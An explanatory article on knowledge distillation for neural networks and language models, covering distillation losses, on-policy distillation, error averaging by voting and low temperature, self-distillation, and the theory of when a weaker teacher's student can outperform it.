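# Distillation chains and whether students can surpass their teachers

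## What distillation is and what surpassing a teacher means

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it for compression, because a small model that learns to reproduce a large model's answers keeps much of the quality and costs much less to run. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also use it to merge several specialist models into one and to pass on long step-by-step reasoning. A student can later serve as a teacher itself, which makes a distillation chain. Whether a student can surpass its teacher depends on what it is trained to match and on what "surpass" means.

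### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far (the prefix), the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again.

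Ordinary training uses text that already exists. At each position, the training program takes the probability $q(y)$ that the model gave to the actual next token $y$ and computes a loss, $-\log q(y)$. The loss is zero when $q(y)$ is 1 and large when $q(y)$ is close to 0. The program then shifts the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This pushes the logit of the actual next token up in proportion to $1-q(y)$, and the logit of every other token down in proportion to that token's probability.

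### Matching the teacher's full probabilities

Bucila and colleagues showed in 2006 that a single small neural network could mimic a large ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions. They ran unlabelled data through the ensemble and trained the small network on the resulting scores. The small network was often as accurate as the ensemble, with a thousandth of the parameters. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the method and named it distillation. They focused on the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. An image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. The ratios between such probabilities carry information about how the teacher generalises.

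Tiny probabilities barely affect the loss, however, so Hinton and colleagues divided all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. With $v_i$ for the teacher's logits and $z_i$ for the student's, the softened probabilities and the loss are

$$p_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},\qquad L=-T^2\sum_i p_i\log q_i .$$

A temperature above 1 flattens both distributions, which also shrinks the training signal. The factor $T^2$ compensates for this, which matters when a developer mixes this loss with the ordinary loss on correct labels. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

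Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split the sum in this loss into two parts: the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the student can lower the loss only by matching the teacher more closely.

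Hinton and colleagues trained a large teacher network that made 67 test errors on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A smaller student network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training that included the teacher's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised a single bias term. They chose the size of that increase using the test set, which slightly inflates the figure. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

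For a language model, the same loss applies at every token. Kim and Rush (2016) tried this on machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* and found that a temperature of 1 worked better than 1.5 or 2.

### Training on the teacher's text

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning beyond Teacher* that obtaining full probabilities from a large language model is often expensive or infeasible, so developers commonly train the student on text the teacher has written instead, using the ordinary next-token loss. To see what this loses, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the prefix is "She poured the tea into the".

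| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from full probabilities | Push if the teacher's sample is "cup" | Grade if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.56 |
| mug | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 | −0.20 | +0.34 |
| piano | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.38 | −0.40 | −3.00 |

A "push" here is the direction and relative size of one training step on the student's logit, at temperature 1. With full probabilities it is the teacher's probability minus the student's, and this one position is enough to show that "mug" is a good alternative and "piano" a bad one. With a single sampled "cup", the student's "mug" goes down along with its "piano", though the teacher rates "mug" higher than the student does. (At temperature 2 the teacher's probabilities would read 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09, so the lesson about the unlikely token would weigh more.)

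The damage would average out if the teacher continued this same prefix many times. The teacher would write "mug" in 28% of cases, and the average push would be exactly +0.30, +0.08 and −0.38. In this sense, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, calls sampled text an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But a long prefix rarely appears twice in a training set, so a student that sees only text needs more of it to learn the same thing.

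Kim and Rush introduced this form for translation. They ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept its highest-scoring translation of each, and trained the student on those translations. The method worked even though, in the German–English case, the teacher gave the kept translation an average probability of only 1.3%. On the larger of their two tasks, it beat matching the teacher's probabilities word by word. Much of today's distillation takes this form, including the training of the students of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Training on the teacher's unfiltered answers is called imitation, while filtered distillation keeps only the answers that pass a check, such as having a correct final result.

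Training on prefixes from the teacher or a fixed dataset, whether it uses text or probabilities, doesn't let the student practice continuing its own text, mistakes included, as it must in use. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states can, in the worst case, grow into a total error of order $\epsilon n^2$ over $n$ steps. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches.

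### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation lets the student write and uses the teacher only for grading. The student produces an answer, the teacher processes it in one pass, and each token receives the grade

$$A_t=\log p(y_t)-\log q(y_t),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token after the same prefix. A positive grade makes the token more likely next time, a negative one less likely. The last column of the table gives these grades for the tea example. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, they average −0.91, and that is the KL divergence taken in reverse, with a minus sign:

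$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}=0.91 .$$

The forward divergence for the same numbers is 0.43. The reverse divergence is larger because it weights each disagreement by the student's own probability, and this student puts 40% on a token that the teacher nearly excludes. If a student is too small to match the teacher everywhere, minimizing forward divergence pushes it to cover everything the teacher might write, even if it also produces some nonsense in between, while minimizing reverse divergence allows it to concentrate on a few of the teacher's likely continuations.

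*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) used the forward divergence in its basic version and found that the best divergence depended on the task. With a teacher of about 3 billion parameters, its students improved between 1.7 and 2.1 times as much as students trained with the older methods. The reverse divergence has since become the default, according to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The most common implementation grades only the tokens that the student sampled, according to *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026). A middle course is to compare several candidates at each position, as *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) does with the student's 16 most probable tokens.

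Grading only sampled tokens can lower the probability of a bad token without indicating a better one. In the tea example, the −3.00 on "piano" makes that token less likely and raises the other logits in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. "Cup" therefore gains twice as much as "mug", and a token with almost no probability under the student gains almost nothing, however probable it is under the teacher. Song and Zheng point out this limitation.

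The grades also measure how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not whether its answer is correct. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. Grading with the large teacher's probabilities penalizes the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning but barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the text before it.

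Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards is the main alternative. The model writes answers, a program checks each one against a known solution or a set of tests, and training makes the successful answers more likely. This needs no teacher, but it gives only one signal per answer, while on-policy distillation gives one per token. Distillation can therefore take much less compute. Alibaba's Qwen team reported, in figures that Thinking Machines Lab quotes, that 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6%, while 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4%. As Song and Zheng point out, the 1,800 GPU-hours don't include the compute used to make the stronger teacher.

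### The naive case for a ceiling

All of these losses are lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. This is true for either direction of the divergence, and for training on sampled text if the supply of text is unlimited. A student that reached this minimum would be a copy of its teacher, and would answer each question correctly as often as the teacher does. Real training doesn't reach the minimum, and the student is usually smaller than its teacher. The student should therefore perform worse than its teacher, and performance should tend to fall along a chain of students.

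Yang and colleagues put the first half of this argument into a formula. They add a reference model $r$, for instance the student before training, and a scale $\lambda$. Up to a normalising constant, the best possible student then satisfies

$$\log q=\log p+(\lambda-1)(\log p-\log r).$$

At $\lambda=1$, which is ordinary on-policy distillation, the last term vanishes and the optimum is the teacher. Above 1, the target lies beyond the teacher on the line from the reference model through the teacher. Yang and colleagues tried this with several specialist teachers, each trained by reinforcement learning from the student's own starting model. The single student they produced outperformed each teacher in that teacher's field. A developer who chooses a different target is therefore not limited to the teacher's performance, at least in this favourable setting where teacher and student share a starting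 model.

An imperfect copy can be more accurate than its teacher, contrary to the second half of the naive argument, because the loss penalizes every departure from the teacher, including departures from its mistakes. A student that reproduced all the teacher's right answers and corrected some of its wrong ones would have a positive loss and a higher accuracy. Hinton and colleagues saw a mild form of this in small networks that could not match the soft targets exactly. Adding a small loss term for the true label helped by shifting the networks' deviations towards the correct answer. The naive argument is still right that the plain loss does not favor a correct answer over the teacher's answer, so if a student does surpass its teacher, the advantage has to come from something else.

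### Four comparisons

Reports that a student "surpassed" its teacher can mean quite different things, and the same student can pass one comparison and fail another.

The usual way to compare a student with its teacher is the single-answer comparison, which uses single-sample accuracy (the share of questions a model gets right with one sampled answer each). One answer can be a poor measure of what a teacher can do. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model that can answer directly or reason at length first, on three sets of mathematics problems. Answering directly, it was right in 59.5% of single attempts, but it solved 86.9% of the problems at least once in 32 or 48 tries. With reasoning switched on, it was right in 85.7% of single attempts.

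For this reason, the extra-compute comparison lets the teacher use more inference compute, for example by reasoning longer or by taking a majority vote, which samples many answers and keeps the most frequent. The 86.9% is an upper limit on what a vote over those samples could achieve, since a vote cannot pick an answer that never appeared. In the same experiments, a student half the teacher's size learned from the teacher's reasoning mode and scored 65.1% using its own reasoning. That is above the teacher's score when answering directly and far below its score when reasoning at length, although the teacher's parameters are the same in both cases. A student that beats only the teacher's quick answers provides an existing ability with less compute, which is valuable, but it has not gone beyond what the teacher could already do.

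The no-teacher comparison tests whether the student beats the same model trained without distillation. Hinton and colleagues' small digit-recognition network made 74 errors with distillation and 146 without, though its teacher made only 67. Kim and Rush's best student beat its undistilled counterpart by 4.2 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, when both wrote word by word. A developer deciding whether to distil at all needs this comparison, and its result can depend on whether the teacher's computation is counted. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which the teacher's computation counted towards the distilled student's computing budget. The student therefore had fewer training steps, and at all three sizes it scored lower on average than a model with ordinary pretraining.

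Finally, the breadth comparison covers many abilities, whereas a headline result may rest on one benchmark. Thinking Machines Lab trained a version of Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which damaged its ability to follow instructions, and then repaired the damage by on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The student finished at 41% on questions about the documents, compared with the teacher's 18%, and at 83% on an instruction-following test, compared with the teacher's 85%. On the first test alone, the student more than doubled its teacher's score, but most of that lead came from training on the documents before distillation, and the teacher had never seen them.

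## Theory: how averaging out a teacher's errors lifts a student

The best understood way for a student to surpass its teacher depends on how the teacher's mistakes are distributed. If they are scattered, a student that learns the teacher's usual answers avoids many of them.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose a teacher sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and flips 20% of its labels at random. The student is too small to remember single photographs and learns only about kinds of photograph. For each kind of cat it sees the label "cat" 80% of the time. If it gives "cat" the probability $q$, its average loss is

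$$-0.8\log q-0.2\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.8$. If the student draws its answers from these probabilities, it is right 80% of the time, like its teacher. If it always gives the more probable answer, it is right every time.

Averaging out the teacher's errors takes enough examples of each kind. If there are only five of a kind, three or more will have flipped labels 5.8% of the time, and the student will then learn the wrong answer for that kind. The flips must also be unrelated to anything the student can see. Suppose Pomeranians make up 20% of the photographs, and the teacher's only mistake is to call them all cats. The teacher is still 80% accurate, but the student learns the same mistake and stays at 80% however it picks its answers.

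Most teachers make both sorts of error. For example, a teacher answering two-choice questions might have a 0.6 probability of getting each sampled answer right on 80% of the questions, and a 0.3 probability on the other 20%. The table gives its accuracy when it answers by majority vote.

| Answers sampled per question | Accuracy where each answer is right with probability 0.6 | Accuracy where each answer is right with probability 0.3 | Overall accuracy |
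|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| 5 | 68% | 16% | 58% |
| 25 | 85% | 2% | 68% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A student that learned to give the 25-vote answer at the first attempt would score 68%, above the teacher's 54%. On the harder questions, though, it would almost always be wrong, so even a good checker would rarely find a right answer among its samples. The same checker could pick out right answers from the teacher's samples, which are correct three times in ten on those questions.

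If that student voted on new questions of the same two kinds, it would reach 80%, and a third generation would gain nothing. Accuracy in a chain built on voting therefore stops rising once it reaches the share of questions on which the first teacher's most frequent answer is right. With more than two options, the most frequent answer doesn't need a majority. If the teacher is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 10%, so voting selects the right one.

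Statisticians describe shared errors by the correlation $\rho$ between one voter being right and another being right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of $N$ voters who are right, when each is right with probability $p$:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

At $\rho=0$ this variance shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows, so the majority becomes reliable if $p$ is above one half. At any fixed positive $\rho$, the variance levels off at $p(1-p)\rho$. In the two-choice example, $\rho$ between two samples is only about 0.06, yet voting still fails on a fifth of the questions.

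*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for a vote among different models. In its setup, each model errs when its own hidden bell-curve variable falls below a threshold, and any two of these variables have correlation $\rho$. If every model is right 60% of the time and $\rho$ is 0.25, the formula gives the vote an accuracy of about 69% as the number of models grows without limit.

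Real language models share many errors. On a test of Colombian law, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably explains part of that shortfall. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Averaging several frontier models is therefore less likely to produce a better student.

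Choosing varied models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), varied groups of models gave fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the difference was about 0.9 wrong answers per 100 questions.

### Outperforming every expert in the data

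*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turned the voting argument into a theorem about imitation. The training data comes from $k$ experts, who may be people or models. A randomly chosen expert answers each question, and a reward function $R$ scores the answers. "Transcendence" means that the trained model earns a higher average reward than the best expert.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model $\hat f$ reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. Reward is linear in those probabilities, so

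$$R(\hat f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

A model that samples from what it has learned is therefore only as good as the average expert. Lowering the sampling temperature changes this by shifting probability towards the most likely answers. Close to zero, the model always gives its top answer, which is the one a vote among the experts would favor. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when its top answers score higher, on average, than the best expert's.

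Averaging out errors can work even with a single expert. If an expert picks at random among ten options 90% of the time and gives the right answer otherwise, it is right 19% of the time and gives each wrong answer only 9% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and always gives the most likely answer is therefore always right. The theorem also covers specialists who each know one field perfectly and guess elsewhere. Their guesses spread evenly over the options, so the specialist who knows the answer makes it the most common one.

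To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters to continue the written records of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models never received the rules, a picture of the board or a score for good moves. Each model was then rated by playing 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

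By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning after a move from 37.8% to 39.95% for the model capped at 1000. Most of this increase came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety. In common positions, the moves of players rated below 1000 varied most, those of players below 1300 varied less, and those of players below 1500 varied least. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Stronger players may instead share gaps in their understanding, which voting cannot fill.

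This explanation fits the theorem, but it rests on three models. The two that improved both ended near 1500, so a limit on what such a small network can learn from game records could produce the same pattern. The theorem also assumes all the experts answer the same questions, while most chess positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data. For those positions, the network has to pool moves from positions it treats as similar, which the theorem doesn't cover.

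Lowering the temperature needs no extra inference compute, so the two successful models really did beat their teachers in the single-answer comparison. The players would have been much harder to beat if they had voted on each move. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### When experts know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, calls the averaging of independent errors "skill denoising" and adds two other routes to surpassing a teacher, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". The researchers built a network of facts about fictional entities, had simulated experts write paragraphs from partly false versions of it, and trained small language models on the text. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the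 facts. A model trained on text from 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but its accuracy stayed near 20% at temperature 1.

Skill selection can work even when people outside a field share the same misconception, if experts write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a doctor who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's would each score 70% on a test that covers both fields equally. If each writes only about their own field, a model that imitates their text would score 90%, even without lowering the temperature. Zhang and colleagues' proof that plain sampling cannot beat the best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any question. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, the model's accuracy came close to 100% with enough experts, although each knew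 only 1% or 10% of the facts. It fell as the experts wrote more about what they did not know.

Skill generalization means combining facts that no single expert holds together, such as where a person was born and which currency that place uses. It is the only one of the three routes that yields answers none of the teachers could have given, but it was also much harder. A model with a billion parameters learned from single facts and from 80,000 combinations, each within one expert's knowledge. It then answered 34% of the questions that joined facts from different experts, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Its score rose above 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

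### Self-distillation as stronger averaging

In self-distillation, teacher and student have the same architecture and usually learn from the same examples. The student gets no new information, yet it often scores higher than the teacher. Averaging can explain this too, if the teacher has partly memorised the wrong labels in its training data.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) gives a formula for a simplified classifier with $K$ classes. After $t$ rounds of training, where the first round produces the teacher, the prediction for one example is

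$$p^t\,(\text{its own label})+(q^t-p^t)\,(\text{average label of its true class})+\frac{1-q^t}{K}.$$

The last term is the same for every class. The constant $p$ is smaller than the constant $q$, so the example's own label loses influence fastest. The table shows how much probability the model gives to the true class in the cats and dogs example, with 20% of the labels wrong and illustrative values of $p=0.5$ and $q=0.95$.

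| Rounds of training | Wrongly labelled photograph | Correctly labelled photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher) | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 2 (first student) | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The teacher narrowly misclassifies the wrongly labelled photographs, because similar photographs with correct labels raise the probability it gives the correct class to 0.39. The first student trains on that 0.39 instead of the original label's 0, and the same similar photographs raise its prediction above one half, so it classifies the wrongly labelled photographs correctly. However, it is less confident about the other photographs, and after many rounds of distillation the model can barely tell the classes apart. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* also shows that, for some numbers of rounds, the student correctly classifies wrongly labelled examples that the teacher gets wrong.

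Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, proved a similar result for logistic regression, a standard two-class method. At one setting of the regularization (the penalty that keeps a model simple), the student classifies every example correctly when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are flipped, while the teacher's error rate equals the share of flipped labels. When few labels are flipped, the teacher is already perfect, and when too many are flipped, the student fails as well. The proof assumes that any two training examples of the same class are equally similar and that examples of different classes have nothing in common, which is far tidier than real data.

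Their experiments with image classifiers broadly agree with the theory. They trained only the last layer of a network, with the teacher's predictions as the student's only targets. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, the student beat its teacher by 2.5 percentage points when 10% of the labels were corrupted at random and by 8.5 points when 50% were. With no added corruption, students did slightly worse than their teachers on all three datasets tested. The method also helped when the wrong labels came only from similar classes, such as one fish for another. The correct label was still the most common one in each class, so averaging could recover it.

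Das and Sanghavi also train the student on a mixture of the teacher's predictions, with weight $\xi$, and the original labels, with weight $1-\xi$. In linear regression, a higher $\xi$ makes the student less sensitive to random noise but moves it further from the truth on average. When labels are very noisy, the best $\xi$ can exceed 1, so the student moves away from the original labels. But Das and Sanghavi also prove that in some cases the best self-distillation is no better than optimally tuning the teacher's ordinary regularization.

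Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain why repetition eventually does harm. They treat a model as a sum of basic patterns, each with a strength $d_k$ that depends on the regularization and the training inputs. Every round multiplies a pattern's contribution to the predictions by

$$\frac{d_k}{d_k+c_t},$$

where $c_t$ is a positive number set by how closely that round must fit its targets. With $c_t$ fixed at 0.1, a pattern of strength 1 keeps 75% of its contribution after three rounds, while one of strength 0.1 keeps 12.5%. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, the model improves. But the strong ones shrink as well, and eventually a model that predicts zero everywhere fits the targets closely enough. When Mobahi and colleagues fitted 11 noisy points from a sine curve, the fit at first improved, then became too flat,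 and collapsed after four rounds. Image classifiers also improved at first and then declined over many rounds.

In this analysis, each student sees only the previous model's predictions. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, instead kept the original labels in the mixture and tuned $\xi$ separately for each round. In linear regression, each round adds one more control over how strongly the model shrinks each direction in the data, and $r$ rounds are enough to shrink each of $r$ independent directions by the best amount. In the most favourable cases, this cuts the avoidable error by a factor of about $r$ compared with ordinary regularized regression.

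Those cases require the data to vary by a different amount in every direction and the true relationship to lie along just one of them. If the data vary equally in all directions, or the true relationship is spread evenly over them, repeated self-distillation gains nothing. On real air-quality measurements, two rounds cut the test error by 47%, while one round barely helped. On a dataset of household energy use, self-distillation brought no gain. Pareek and colleagues chose the weights using held-out true labels, and one of the best weights for the air-quality data was −16.2. Much of the improvement therefore depends on information that a student trained only on its teacher's outputs wouldn't have.

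### Sharpening a model towards its own best answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, apply a related idea to a language model that learns from its own text. Such training cannot create information, but it can make information easier to use. They observe that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. "Sharpening" trains a model to give, at the first attempt, the answers it rates highest. In their main analysis, the rating is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer.

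A model can fail to produce its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose 60% of its answers begin with token A and then split evenly among three continuations, so each of these answers has probability 0.2. The other 40% begin with token B, and 90% of those continue the same way, so that answer has probability 0.36. If the model always takes the most probable next token, it starts with A and misses this answer. Sampling many complete answers and keeping the most probable one would probably find it, and training the model on the answers kept makes this search unnecessary later. Huang and colleagues prove that once the most probable answer has a probability above one half, choosing the top token at each step always finds it.

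The cost depends on how rarely the model produces its best answer $y^*(x)$ to a prompt $x$. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the original model. If the best answer always has probability 0.01, $C$ is 100. If it is 100 tokens long and each token has probability 0.9, $C$ is about 38,000. For methods that draw a fixed number of samples per prompt and look up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to $C$. Their fine-tuning method comes close to this bound, provided that the student is able to represent the selected answers. A reinforcement-learning version that actively explores can avoid the dependence on $C$, but only under further assumptions about the models.

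These guarantees concern reaching the most probable answer, which helps only if that answer is good. In tests with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat choosing the top token at each step, and fine-tuning on such picks preserved gains in the cases Huang and colleagues tried. On a set of mathematics problems, one model's correct answers tended to have higher probability than its incorrect ones. But when a model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, sharpening makes it produce that answer more often, as would training it on its own majority votes, and the mistake can't be detected from the model's own probabilities.

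## Theory: what a student's own knowledge adds, and where the limits lie

Averaging cannot fix a mistake that the teacher makes every time. A student may still avoid it if the student has learned something that the teacher hasn't, usually from broader pretraining. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger student trains on a weaker teacher's labels and becomes more accurate than that teacher. OpenAI researchers saw this in 2023 when they trained GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2, and theorists have since tried to work out when it should happen. A teacher that consistently mislabels something, like the one that calls every Pomeranian a cat, is a hard test for any of these theories.

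### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat the student's knowledge as a restriction on what it can learn. Pretraining gives the student a fixed set of features, and training on the teacher's labels only determines how to combine them. Let $g$ be the truth, $w$ the weak teacher and $s$ the student, each a function that assigns a number to every input. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference, $d(a,b)=\mathbb E[(a(x)-b(x))^2]$. The student can represent a set $V$ of functions, and it picks the one closest to the teacher.

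The theorem assumes that $V$ contains the truth and that $V$ is convex, which means that it also contains every weighted average of its members. The set of all linear combinations of fixed features is convex. Now move the student a small fraction $t$ of the way towards the truth. The result is still in $V$, so it cannot be closer to the teacher than the student already is:

$$d(s,w)\le d(s+t(g-s),\,w)=d(s,w)+2t\,\mathbb E[(g-s)(s-w)]+t^2d(s,g).$$

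Subtracting $d(s,w)$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $\mathbb E[(g-s)(s-w)]\ge 0$. The teacher's error therefore satisfies

$$d(w,g)=d(s,g)+d(s,w)+2\,\mathbb E[(g-s)(s-w)]\ge d(s,g)+d(s,w),$$

which rearranges to

$$d(s,g)\le d(w,g)-d(s,w).$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit.

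Suppose rents rise by the same amount with each extra room, and the student's features allow it to fit only straight lines. The table gives monthly rents in hundreds of euros.

| Rooms | True rent | Teacher's label | Student's closest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 23 |

The teacher's average squared error is 5, the disagreement is 4, and the student's error is 1. (The two sides are exactly equal here because straight lines form a linear set. For a general convex set, the student can do better than the bound.)

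The teacher's labels contain two consistent errors, a bend and an overstatement of 100 euros for every flat. The student fits a straight line, so it cannot reproduce the bend, but it reproduces the overstatement exactly. If the overstatement were the teacher's only error, the disagreement between student and teacher would be zero and the student would be just as wrong as the teacher. The student therefore removes a consistent error only to the extent that its features cannot express it.

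In simulations with small neural networks, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain over its teacher almost exactly matched the disagreement between them. When they swapped the two models, so that the one with worse features learned from the one with better features, the student did worse than its teacher by about the amount they disagreed. The larger network also became the worse of the two when both had much less pretraining data. A developer therefore cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the student is better or worse than its teacher.

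The exact inequality also fits real data less well. Charikar and colleagues trained a model of molecules on labels from several smaller models. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the teacher's error minus the disagreement correctly identified the best student, but that student's error was 1.07, above the inequality's limit of 0.90. A second theorem adds error terms for students that cannot represent the truth exactly or that are trained on a limited number of labels.

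### Dropping the convexity assumption

Classifiers usually break the convexity assumption, because averaging the probabilities of two softmax models generally gives something that no single such model can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, took a first step. They extended the inequality to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the KL divergence. Each is built from a convex function $\phi$:

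$$D_\phi(a,b)=\phi(a)-\phi(b)-\nabla\phi(b)\cdot(a-b).$$

Their proof still needed either a convex set or a student that mixes several strong models.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth. In return, their inequality holds only on average over training runs, and it has a remainder. For squared error it is

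$$\mathbb E\,d(s,g)\le \mathbb E\,d(w,g)-\mathbb E\,d(s,w)+2\sqrt{\mathbb E\,d(s,g)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\,d(s,\bar w_s)},$$

where $\bar w_s$ is the average of all the teachers that could have led to this particular student. If the student matches that average, the remainder vanishes, and the gain equals the scatter of individual teachers around it.

This is close to the voting argument, with teachers from different training runs as the voters. In a linear example with a very large student, the gain tends to $B(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ measures how much the teachers' predictions vary between runs and $\gamma$ is the number of labels per teacher parameter. With half as many labels as parameters, the student avoids half of this variation because it has too few labels to copy all of it. But as with voting, averaging does not remove an error that every run produces.

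### Correcting labels from similar cases

A student's measure of which inputs are similar can help even when the student has the capacity to reproduce the teacher's mistake. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study teachers that mislabel some examples and leave others unlabelled. They try to explain "pseudolabel correction", where the student is more accurate than the labels it learned from, and "coverage expansion", where it also does well on the kinds of examples the teacher never labelled.

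Both effects depend on a condition called expansion, which roughly requires that examples with wrong or missing labels have many neighbours with correct ones. Suppose the teacher labels a Pomeranian as a cat, but correctly labels its nine neighbours in the student's representation, which are small dogs of other breeds. If the student gives close neighbours the same answer, it disagrees with the teacher nine times by calling them all cats but only once by calling them all dogs, so the ordinary training loss favours the correct answer. A photograph without a label gets its answer from its neighbours in the same way.

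The result changes if pretraining has taught the student to sort dogs by breed. A Pomeranian's neighbours are then other Pomeranians, all labelled "cat", and the student learns the false belief. Finer knowledge can therefore make a student more likely to copy a teacher's mistake, because it gives the student a category that matches the mistake exactly. Overall ability alone doesn't determine whether a stronger student corrects a false belief, because that depends on how its representation groups the affected cases.

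### Keeping a hard skill from pretraining

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) considers tasks with an easy part that is specific to the task and a hard part that is common to many tasks. Sorting a hospital's reports, for instance, might require knowing the hospital's own categories, which are easy to learn, and understanding negation, which is hard to learn but useful for many other tasks. A small teacher might learn the categories but miss the negations. A student that already understands negation only needs to learn the categories from the teacher, and can then outperform the teacher.

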